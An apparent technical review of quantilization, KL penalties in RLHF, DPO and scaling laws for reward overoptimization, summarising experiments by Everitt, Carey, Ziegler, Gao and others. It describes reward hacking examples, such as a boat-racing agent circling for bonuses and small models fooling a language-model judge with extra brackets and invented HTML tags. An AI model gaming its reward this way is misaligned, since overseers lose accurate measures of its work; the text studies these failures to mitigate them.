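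Sampling from the best complete policies can also fail when the agent sometimes observes a reward different from the true one, a problem studied in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). If a single corrupt state displays a very high reward and there are many ways to reach it, the top-scoring policies may all just take different routes to that state, and choosing among them at random is useless. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the candidate policies to collect their rewards from separate sets of states. A policy that earns reward in many states is more likely to be selected, because those states are unlikely to all be corrupt. They describe the general version as unsuitable for practical use, since the agent must evaluate every stationary policy, meaning every fixed rule from states to actions.

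A method called quantilal control is more tractable. It attaches hidden costs to states and caps how much more often the new policy visits any state than the reference policy does. The policy maximises

expected proxy reward − η × (largest ratio of state visits)

where η is the average hidden cost under the reference policy. The adversary's best move is again to put all the cost where the ratio is largest. A computer can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the number of states and actions, provided it knows how actions lead from one state to another. In the ten-step example, if the disaster is itself a state, the cap applies to visits to that state and doesn't compound along the way. There is no simple recipe for sampling from the top fraction, because a policy can't choose its visits freely: it often has to pass through one state to reach another.

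### Is a quantilizer a maximiser in disguise?

Quantilization is a form of satisficing, or aiming for a good enough result instead of the best one. A standard worry is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because that is an effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI replies that maximising need not be an effective way to quantilize. If the human reference policy hands control to a maximiser once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. That may still be too often if the result would be catastrophic, but we can use the bound to calculate how rare the act must be under the reference policy to keep the risk acceptable.

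A more technical objection is that a q-quantilizer is equivalent to a maximiser whose output is only log2(1/q) bits long. Take a fixed, random-looking list of strategies from the reference policy. About one in every 1/q strategies is in the top fraction q by proxy reward, so the first of these probably appears near position 1/q. Naming that position takes about log2(1/q) bits, or 6.6 bits when q = 0.01. A maximiser limited to a few more bits than this can therefore match the quantilizer's proxy reward.

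A converse holds for reference policies that favour strategies with short descriptions. The best n-bit strategy then has a reference probability of very roughly 2^(−n), so a quantilizer with q that small does at least as well as that strategy. The objection is that if restricting an AI's output is an inadequate safeguard, quantilization must be inadequate too.

The equivalence correctly measures the amount of selection, and picking the best of 1/q draws is best-of-n sampling. But the cost bound also depends on the reference policy. The converse needs a reference policy under which short computer programs are common, and a short program could build a maximiser. Nobody has reason to think such a policy has a low average cost. A policy based on ordinary human actions would rarely produce a program that builds a maximiser, and 6.6 bits of selection raise that probability by at most a factor of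 100. The objection still shows that a designer can't make a quantilizer safe by choosing q alone.

### Choosing q

If q is too large, the quantilizer keeps many mediocre actions and gains little over the reference policy, but if q is too small, it may keep mostly exploits, as in the 1,000-reply example. If the only way to score well on the proxy is to do harm, no value of q works and the designer needs a different proxy.

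If the designer knows the average overestimate k under the reference policy, the guarantee suggests a value. Suppose proxy reward is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The top fraction q then averages 1 − q/2, and the guaranteed true reward is

1 − q/2 − k/q

This guarantee is largest at q = √(2k) when k is below 0.5. If k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2 and the guarantee is 0.8, compared with 0.48 for the reference policy. If k is 0.5 or more, the best choice is to copy the reference policy. But k measures error in the proxy, which the designer often can't observe. Lowering q visibly raises the score and may cause a loss that nobody sees, so designers will always be tempted to lower it further.

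Everitt and colleagues derive a similar rule from the share of corrupt states, ρ. Their simplest agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent can stay wherever it likes, and that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states qualifies. In the worst case the corrupt states all qualify and have no true reward, so the agent's average true reward is at least

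δ × ( 1 − ρ/(1−δ) )

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √ρ, where ρ is the fraction of states that are corrupt. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, δ is about 0.97, and the agent's average true reward is within about 0.06 of the maximum. An ordinary reward maximiser can lose almost all the true reward here. The square root appears in both rules because shrinking the top fraction raises scores steadily but also raises the share of errors.

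An alternative is to choose among all actions whose proxy reward is within, say, 10% of the maximum. This avoids mediocre actions but is more exposed to exploits. In the 1,000-reply example, the maximum proxy reward is 10, and only the bad reply comes within 10% of it. Capping the proxy at a level that known safe actions can reach makes the rule less dangerous. With a cap of 1, about 100 good replies qualify alongside the bad one, and average true reward rises from −100 to about −0.05, which is still below the reference policy's 0.40.

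How much score a quantilizer loses by using a looser threshold depends on how much better exploits score than intended behaviour. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, a trained agent circled endlessly to collect a bonus instead of finishing the race. Everitt and colleagues note that circling scored only about 20% more than winning. They estimate that by giving up about that much score, a quantilizer could choose from a large range of winning policies.

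### Experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested their agents on a small grid of tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, took the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time. The softmax version chose at random, giving actions with higher estimates a greater chance. The table gives average true reward.

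| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Randomness alone didn't help much, since the softmax agent still spent most of its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers did far better when there were several goal tiles, although their results varied widely between runs because an unlucky draw left some agents on the corrupt tile.

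By the definition, all three thresholds allow only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile. An agent that chose evenly among them would earn 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goals respectively. The results are close to this for two and four goals but much lower for one goal at the higher thresholds. The agents evidently didn't always sample as evenly as the theory assumes.

Carey used more complex tasks and human demonstrations. He altered three standard simulations so that the proxy reward differed from the true one:

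| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | Position to the right | Reaching the goal quickly | 901 |
| Hopper: a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Distance travelled and time upright | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

He ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q. He used values of q as low as 0.01, with five training runs per setting. For comparison, he trained one network to imitate all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent to maximise the proxy.

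The maximisers exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Each earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers earned a higher true reward in every task.

Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper was substantially better. Larger values of q made little difference there, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Carey's abstract presents quantilization as outperforming the baselines on these tasks, but the results fully support this only for the comparison with the maximisers.

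The results also don't match the theory. The guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, the one task of the three where the hidden term is always a penalty, but quantilization did best in Hopper, where errors can go either way. Carey points out that the trained networks only approximate a quantilizer and learn from a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. Scarce data may have mattered a good deal, since the top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

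## The KL penalty in training from human feedback

A KL penalty lowers the policy's training score as it moves away from the reference policy, so moving further away raises the score only if the gain in proxy reward exceeds the added penalty. Unlike a quantilizer, it doesn't cap how much an action's probability can grow.

### The objective and its solution

For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

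E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π0)

E_π is the average over replies from π, and β is the price of one nat of divergence in units of proxy reward. The best policy comes from exponential tilting, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(U/β) and rescales:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y) exp(U(y)/β)

To check this, take logarithms and solve for the proxy reward, which gives U(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β ln Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into

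β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

Suppose a model can give three replies: an ordinary one, a good one and one that exploits a flaw in the reward model.

| Reply | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 2 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
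| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 70% | 56% | 2% |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 29% | 38% | 7% |
| Exploit | −1 | 4 | 1% | 6% | 91% |

At β = 2 the multipliers are 1, 1.65 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.48 and 0.07, which add up to Z = 1.25, and dividing by Z gives the percentages. At β = 0.5 the exploit's multiplier is e⁸, or 2,981, which far outweighs its low starting probability. The KL divergence is 0.08 nats at β = 2 and 3.95 nats at β = 0.5. Average true reward rises from 0.28 under the reference policy to 0.32 at β = 2, then falls to −0.85 at β = 0.5.

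Each extra β of proxy reward multiplies a reply's odds relative to another reply by e, about 2.7. If all scores lie within a range of width R, no reply can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. This limit is loose, and it disappears if scores have no upper bound.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, since multiplying all scores by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's replies. They used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles. With this value, the ideal policy multiplies a summary's odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, for each standard deviation of extra score.

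Training may stop well short of the ideal policy. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between the trained policy and the ideal one after 2 million sampled texts, though longer training largely closed it. How far a policy moves from the reference therefore depends on how long it is trained as well as on β.

### From melodies to InstructGPT

The penalty came to sequence models from KL control, a branch of control theory. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on melodies and then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory. The rules couldn't capture everything that makes a melody good, so the researchers also penalised divergence from a frozen copy of the original network. They note that an earlier method, Ψ-learning, had used the previous iteration's policy as its reference, as a trust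 region does. They kept their own reference fixed to preserve what the network had learned from data.

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same penalty to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and replaced hand-written rules with a reward model trained on human comparisons. When the task was to sound positive, a model trained with 5,000 comparisons wrote continuations that labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time.

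OpenAI's InstructGPT used this method at a larger scale in 2022. In its objective, as given by Wu and colleagues, the reference policy is a model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. An optional third term rewards assigning high probability to the original pre-training text. OpenAI added this term to reduce performance losses on other language tasks, which suggests that the KL penalty alone did not preserve all of the model's abilities.

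### Charging each token and adjusting β

RLHF can apply the penalty to each token, even though the reward model usually scores only the finished reply, because the logarithm of a reply's probability ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. When a token has become less likely than it was under the reference policy, its penalty is negative and adds to the reward. The summed log ratio equals the KL divergence only when averaged over many replies.

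GRPO is a variant of PPO that compares each reply's score with the average for a group of replies to the same prompt. Wu and colleagues explain that it subtracts the KL penalty directly from the training objective instead of from the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

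error = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 15, the relative error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. If the measured divergence is 9, β falls by 1%. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates, so the controller steers the policy towards the KL target but does not enforce it.

Two later papers found that adaptive control could fail. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward under PPO began to drop midway through training. The paper attributes this to the policy moving so far from the reference that the penalty dominated the reward. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) reports discarding every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20, because the authors had found that high values tended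 to accompany repetitive text that exploited the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues set KL targets of 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for positive sentiment, in continuations of 24 tokens. That is only 0.25 to 0.42 nats per token, but it adds up to a large distance over the whole reply. A policy within 6 nats of the reference could raise the frequency of some class of harmful replies from one in a million to about 48%. Whether training does this depends on how the reward model scores those replies, so the penalty at these settings offers no worst-case guarantee comparable to a quantilizer's.

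### What the penalty is for

Researchers have given several reasons for the penalty, and only some of them concern reward error. It helps to split the penalty into two parts:

−β KL(π‖π0) = β E_π[ln π0(y)] + β × (entropy of π)

The first part favours replies that are likely under the reference policy. The second favours spreading probability over many replies, since entropy measures how spread out a distribution is.

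Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty partly to keep the new policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid, which is the purpose that bears on Goodhart's law. They also tested the alternative of collecting fresh human judgements as the policy changed. This made almost no difference for the style tasks, with labellers splitting 50–50 between the two versions on sentiment and 48–52 on descriptiveness. For summaries, labellers preferred the version with fresh judgements, so the penalty did not fully replace new data. The penalty also could not correct the labellers' own habits. The summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences, which the original model already did sometimes and which labellers may have used as a quick sign of accuracy.

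Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only style in the continuation tasks and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference policy thus supplies part of the true reward that the proxy leaves out. This works if text that is likely under the reference policy is usually coherent, but it doesn't help with qualities that the reference policy lacks.

The KL penalty keeps the policy's replies diverse. Without it, according to Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring reply, or several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even with a perfect reward model. Someone who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones. Preventing collapse requires the entropy part of the penalty. Jaques and colleagues also tried adding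 only the other part to the reward, and the optimal policy was then deterministic, like the agent in the quantilizer literature that picks the single action with the highest combined score.

Some developers keep the KL penalty because it makes training less erratic, whether or not the reward is accurate. For this purpose, a recent policy would be as good a reference as the original model, but keeping the reward model on familiar inputs requires a reference close to the reward model's training data.

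A developer can't conclude from better results that a KL penalty has reduced exploitation of the reward, because the penalty may have improved fluency or prevented collapse instead.

### The reference policy as a prior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted solution π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy π0 as the prior and exp(U/β) as the evidence. As the derivation above shows, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*). This is variational inference, which fits a manageable distribution to a posterior that is hard to compute.

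Under the Bayesian interpretation, training can fail in two ways. The target π* may be wrong because the reward doesn't express what people want, or training may not reach the target. The interpretation also connects training with methods that leave the model unchanged. For example, if a dialogue system must never swear, the posterior is the reference policy conditioned on not swearing, and the system can sample from it by discarding replies that contain swear words. A quantilizer similarly conditions the reference policy on a score in the top fraction q.

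Korbak and colleagues argue that the method works because it minimises divergence from a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without the penalty leads to collapse, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. This is good evidence that aiming at a distribution preserves fluency and diversity, but it doesn't show that π* is the right distribution.

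The weak point is the evidence term. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the strength of evidence depends on how often it would appear if the hypothesis were false. Here the designer chooses to weight a score of U by a factor of exp(U/β). In the three-reply example with β = 0.5, the exploit's score counts as 2,981 to 1 evidence for it over the ordinary reply. If one bad reply in 100 would get such a score by mistake, the score should count for at most 100 to 1. The standard formula has no model of reward error, which a Bayesian who took that error seriously would include in the likelihood.

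Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are vulnerable to inputs that exploit their flaws, and that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. The account also doesn't yet explain why reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found. The Bayesian reading thus justifies the form of the penalty for someone who already trusts the reward, but it doesn't justify the claim that the penalty protects against a bad reward.

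### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) includes the same penalty without computing it. The tilted solution implies that U(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β ln Z. Z is the same for two replies to the same prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards, which depends only on the two probability ratios. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on pairs of replies, without a reward model. As Wu and colleagues describe, it raises the log ratio of the preferred reply relative to that of the rejected one, with β as a multiplier.

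A small β permits enormous changes here too. In the usual model of preferences, a 90% chance of preferring one reply to another corresponds to a reward difference of 2.2. Fitting that difference exactly changes the odds between the two replies by a factor of 9 when β = 1, and by a factor of about 3.5 billion when β = 0.1.

DPO is equivalent to training with a KL penalty only at the ideal solution. It fits a fixed set of pairs and doesn't sample from the policy during training, so nothing measures how far the policy has moved on other replies. Ackermann and colleagues note a known problem in which DPO lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected reply. The lost probability must go to replies outside the pair, and the comparison gives no information about those.

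We can also use the optimal policy at one value of β to find the optimal policy at others. Since π*(y)/π0(y) is proportional to exp(U(y)/β), raising that ratio to the power λ gives the ratio for β/λ, up to a constant factor. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this relation to estimate the policy at other values of β without training separate models, and chooses β separately for each training pair.

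### Dropping the penalty for automatically checked answers

Developers differ on whether to use the KL penalty when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues' 2025 survey describes most such systems, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, as using GRPO with a standard KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the Chinese company Zhipu AI dropped the penalty for GLM-4.5, and the Allen Institute for AI dropped it for Olmo 3, as DAPO does, to let the model move further from its starting point. They report that Moonshot AI kept it for Kimi K2 for stability.

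This makes sense if reward error is small. A check against a known answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and solving hard problems may require reasoning that the starting model rarely produces. Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, support the distinction. They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with answers judged by either a fixed rule or another language model. The table shows the share of test problems answered correctly.

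| Source of reward | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With a fixed rule, the penalty hurt the smaller model and made almost no difference to the larger one. With a judge, the larger model fell from 37.5% to 1.9% when trained without the penalty, even though the judge could see the correct answer. The smaller model, also trained without regularisation, learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The comparison is rough because it used a single, untuned penalty strength and only one run of each 1.5B experiment.

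A fixed rule can still push training in the wrong direction. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the unpenalised model kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250 but got worse on harder ones. Ackermann and colleagues class this as reward hacking, though no individual answer fools the checker. Uneven learning is perhaps a better description, because the average reward gives equal weight to easy and hard questions.

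### Resetting the reference policy

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If each round of training reaches its ideal solution, the first gives π1 ∝ π0 exp(U/β). The second starts from π1 and gives π2 ∝ π0 exp(2U/β). After k rounds,

πk ∝ π0 exp(kU/β)

This is the ideal solution for a single run with penalty β/k, so in theory resets offer no more protection than a weaker penalty. In the three-reply example, four rounds at β = 2 produce the same policy as one run at β = 0.5. The first round moves the policy only 0.08 nats from the original reference, but after the fourth it is 3.95 nats away and gives the exploit 91% of the time.

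Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless found that resets gave higher true reward. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained the proxy reward models on about 278,000 pairs of summaries labelled by this "gold" model. They then compared ordinary GRPO, with a fixed reference, against GRPO with a reset every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model scored each policy's summary higher than the dataset's reference summary.

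| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped a good deal in three of the four cases, and a weaker penalty doesn't explain the improvement. For Pythia 1B, none of the fixed penalty strengths tested matched the resets. In one comparison, a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run without them at β = 0.06 had similar proxy reward after 1,200 steps, but the run with resets had much higher gold reward. Lowering β in stages, so that the ideal policy matched the one under resets at every stage, gave better results than a constant β but still fell short of resets.

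The ideal solution describes only the policy that training would end at, and the authors think the path there also matters. In each round, the proxy reward rose quickly and then levelled off. With further training, the gradient shrank and the policy settled in a flatter region, where small changes to the model's parameters had less effect on the proxy reward. The reward model's error on the policy's current replies also fell. Resetting the reference to this policy meant that the next round began where the proxy was more accurate.

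Their theoretical argument is that flatness in the parameters implies that small changes to a reply have little effect on its score. If true reward also changes gradually between similar replies, a sharp peak in the proxy is probably an error, and a policy in a flat region avoids such peaks. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise. Language models don't fit this assumption, and even the distance between two replies is hard to define. True reward can also change abruptly, since changing one digit can make a correct mathematical answer wrong. The argument also doesn't cover broad regions where the proxy is consistently too high.

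### Penalising the gradient instead

If flatness is what helps, training can aim for it directly. Ackermann and colleagues' gradient regularisation drops the KL penalty and maximises

E_π[U] − γ × ‖gradient of E_π[U]‖²

where γ sets the strength. To estimate the effect of the second term, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly in that direction, computes the gradient again and compares the two. This raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, but generating the replies took 7.4 seconds, so the extra cost was small. The method uses no reference policy and places no limit on distance.

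They compared it with the other methods on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied both the preferences for training the reward models and the final judgements. The table gives the share of replies that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference reply.

| Qwen 2.5 model | No regularisation | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
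| 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

Resets did worse than the ordinary KL penalty on the two larger models, so their advantage in summarisation doesn't carry over reliably. Gradient regularisation did best at every size, but in repeats of the 1.5B experiment with new starting models and reward models, resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4% to 40.2%. On GSM8K with a language-model judge, gradient regularisation reached 41.0% and 67.8% for the two model sizes, compared with 24.2% and 55.5% for the KL penalty.

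These results suggest that staying close to a reference policy is one way to avoid reward error, but perhaps not the best. The evidence comes from one paper and models of at most 3 billion parameters, and it gives no bound on harm. A flat region of the proxy reward can be far from any behaviour that people have checked.

### Penalising only suspicious outputs

Another approach keeps the KL penalty but applies it selectively. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that, for image generators, penalising accurately scored images only slows learning. Their method ranks the images in each batch by proxy reward and compares each image's rank with its average rank under two other reward models. It penalises only the 10% or so of images whose proxy rank most exceeds that average. It also resets the reference when the divergence passes a threshold, and gives extra weight to good images that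 differ from the rest of their group.

In one test, the proxy reward measured whether images contained the requested objects in the right number and arrangement. To check image quality, He and colleagues used HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not part of training.

| Training method | Proxy reward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
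| GRPO with a KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the unpenalised score and avoided most of the loss in quality, though its images still rated slightly below the original model's and clearly below those produced with the ordinary penalty. The selection works only if the other reward models don't share the proxy's errors. An image that all three models overrate ranks high on each, so the method treats its score as reliable and doesn't penalise it.

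## How true reward changes with distance from the reference

To choose a sensible KL penalty or budget, designers need to know how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its reference. Measuring this with human judges is expensive because each distance measured requires many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a large reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Later work still uses their design and formulas.

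### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and used them as proxies. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty. They scaled the gold scores to have variance 1 and shifted them so that the starting model averaged zero.

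Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold reward closely followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n: V(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: V(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the measurements, with different values for each method and proxy. This β is not the strength of a KL penalty. A larger α makes gold reward rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

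Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. Gold reward then peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a gain of one standard deviation. Reaching that peak takes about 148 draws. The gain falls to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks at d = 7.4, or 55 nats, with a gain of 1.48 standard deviations.

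| KL divergence | d | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 nats | 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 9 nats | 3 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 nats | 4 | 0.00 | 1.29 |

These constants are invented, but the pattern matches the measurements. Gold reward took far more KL divergence to rise and to fall under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, and it peaked higher.

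Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the reference, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

The curves are smooth only because they average over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the reply with the highest proxy reward out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55 on the gold model.

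Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall in gold reward. If true reward and reward error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected true reward of a reply with proxy reward u is

u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of any gain in proxy reward is real. True reward then rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls, so the decline requires either other kinds of noise or errors that depend on the reply. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

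### Larger proxies, more data and fresh labels

Larger proxies gave higher gold reward, and the reward peaked farther from the reference. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because the peak's location depends exponentially on α/β, a small decrease in β can move it much farther out. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 to about 400 nats. A designer who extrapolates from small proxies could therefore badly misjudge a safe distance even if the formula is right.

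More training data also helped, although its effect on α and β was less regular. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons improved gold reward substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons left it unchanged.

Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. They tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

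The formula also gives a prediction for training that periodically replaces the reward model with one trained on fresh labels. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same. Adding up the gains gives

V = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The extra gain from k rounds is βd ln k. In the example, four rounds would raise gold reward at d = 7.4 from about 1.5 to 3.5. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they note that it must fail for large k, because each round becomes too short for the formula to hold.

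All these results compare one reward model with another. If labellers prefer replies that only look good, the gold model learns to score those replies highly, and that score counts as true reward in the experiment.

### What adding a KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning experiment with several strengths of KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, a penalised policy got a higher proxy reward than an unpenalised one, but not a measurably higher gold reward. The penalty only made the policy stop at a lower KL divergence on the same gold reward curve, so it had the same effect on gold reward as ending training early.

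This is compatible with the higher scores that Ackermann and colleagues obtained with a KL penalty. A penalised run can end with more true reward than an unpenalised run of the same length because it finishes nearer the peak. Showing that the penalty does more than early stopping would require comparing the penalised run with the unpenalised run at its best point.

The result comes from one policy and one proxy, each with 1.2 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be sensitive to training settings. PPO's clipping also slowed the policy's movement away from the starting model in every run. The researchers could not explain why clipping seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did.

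### The same curve in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but true reward shows a similar rise and fall as the policy moves away from the reference. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 other posts with the summaries in the dataset.

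Win rates generally rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a weak penalty performed best after training on a quarter of the data. Further training increased their divergence and lowered their win rate. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference at the same settings and deteriorated almost immediately.

IPO stayed closer to the reference, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. DPO's loss keeps falling as the log ratios of the preferred and rejected replies move further apart. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap between them and rises if the gap grows larger, which probably explains the difference.

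Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiment therefore supports d as the natural unit of distance but doesn't show which of the two formulas is better. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

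Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by showing that very different policies can fit the training pairs equally well. Suppose a model can give replies A, B and C, which are equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal probability. A policy that gives C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each therefore fits as well as the reference policy does, although the data contain no votes on C.

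For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy in predicting which reply people preferred, which can be measured during training, was almost unrelated to its win rate, so choosing when to stop training requires other evidence.

### The most that any policy can gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, explain why true reward at first grows roughly in proportion to d. In their model, each possible reply has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The reference policy ignores reward when it chooses a reply, so it earns μ on average. Any policy within a KL budget of K then satisfies

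E_π[V] − μ ≤ σ√(2K)

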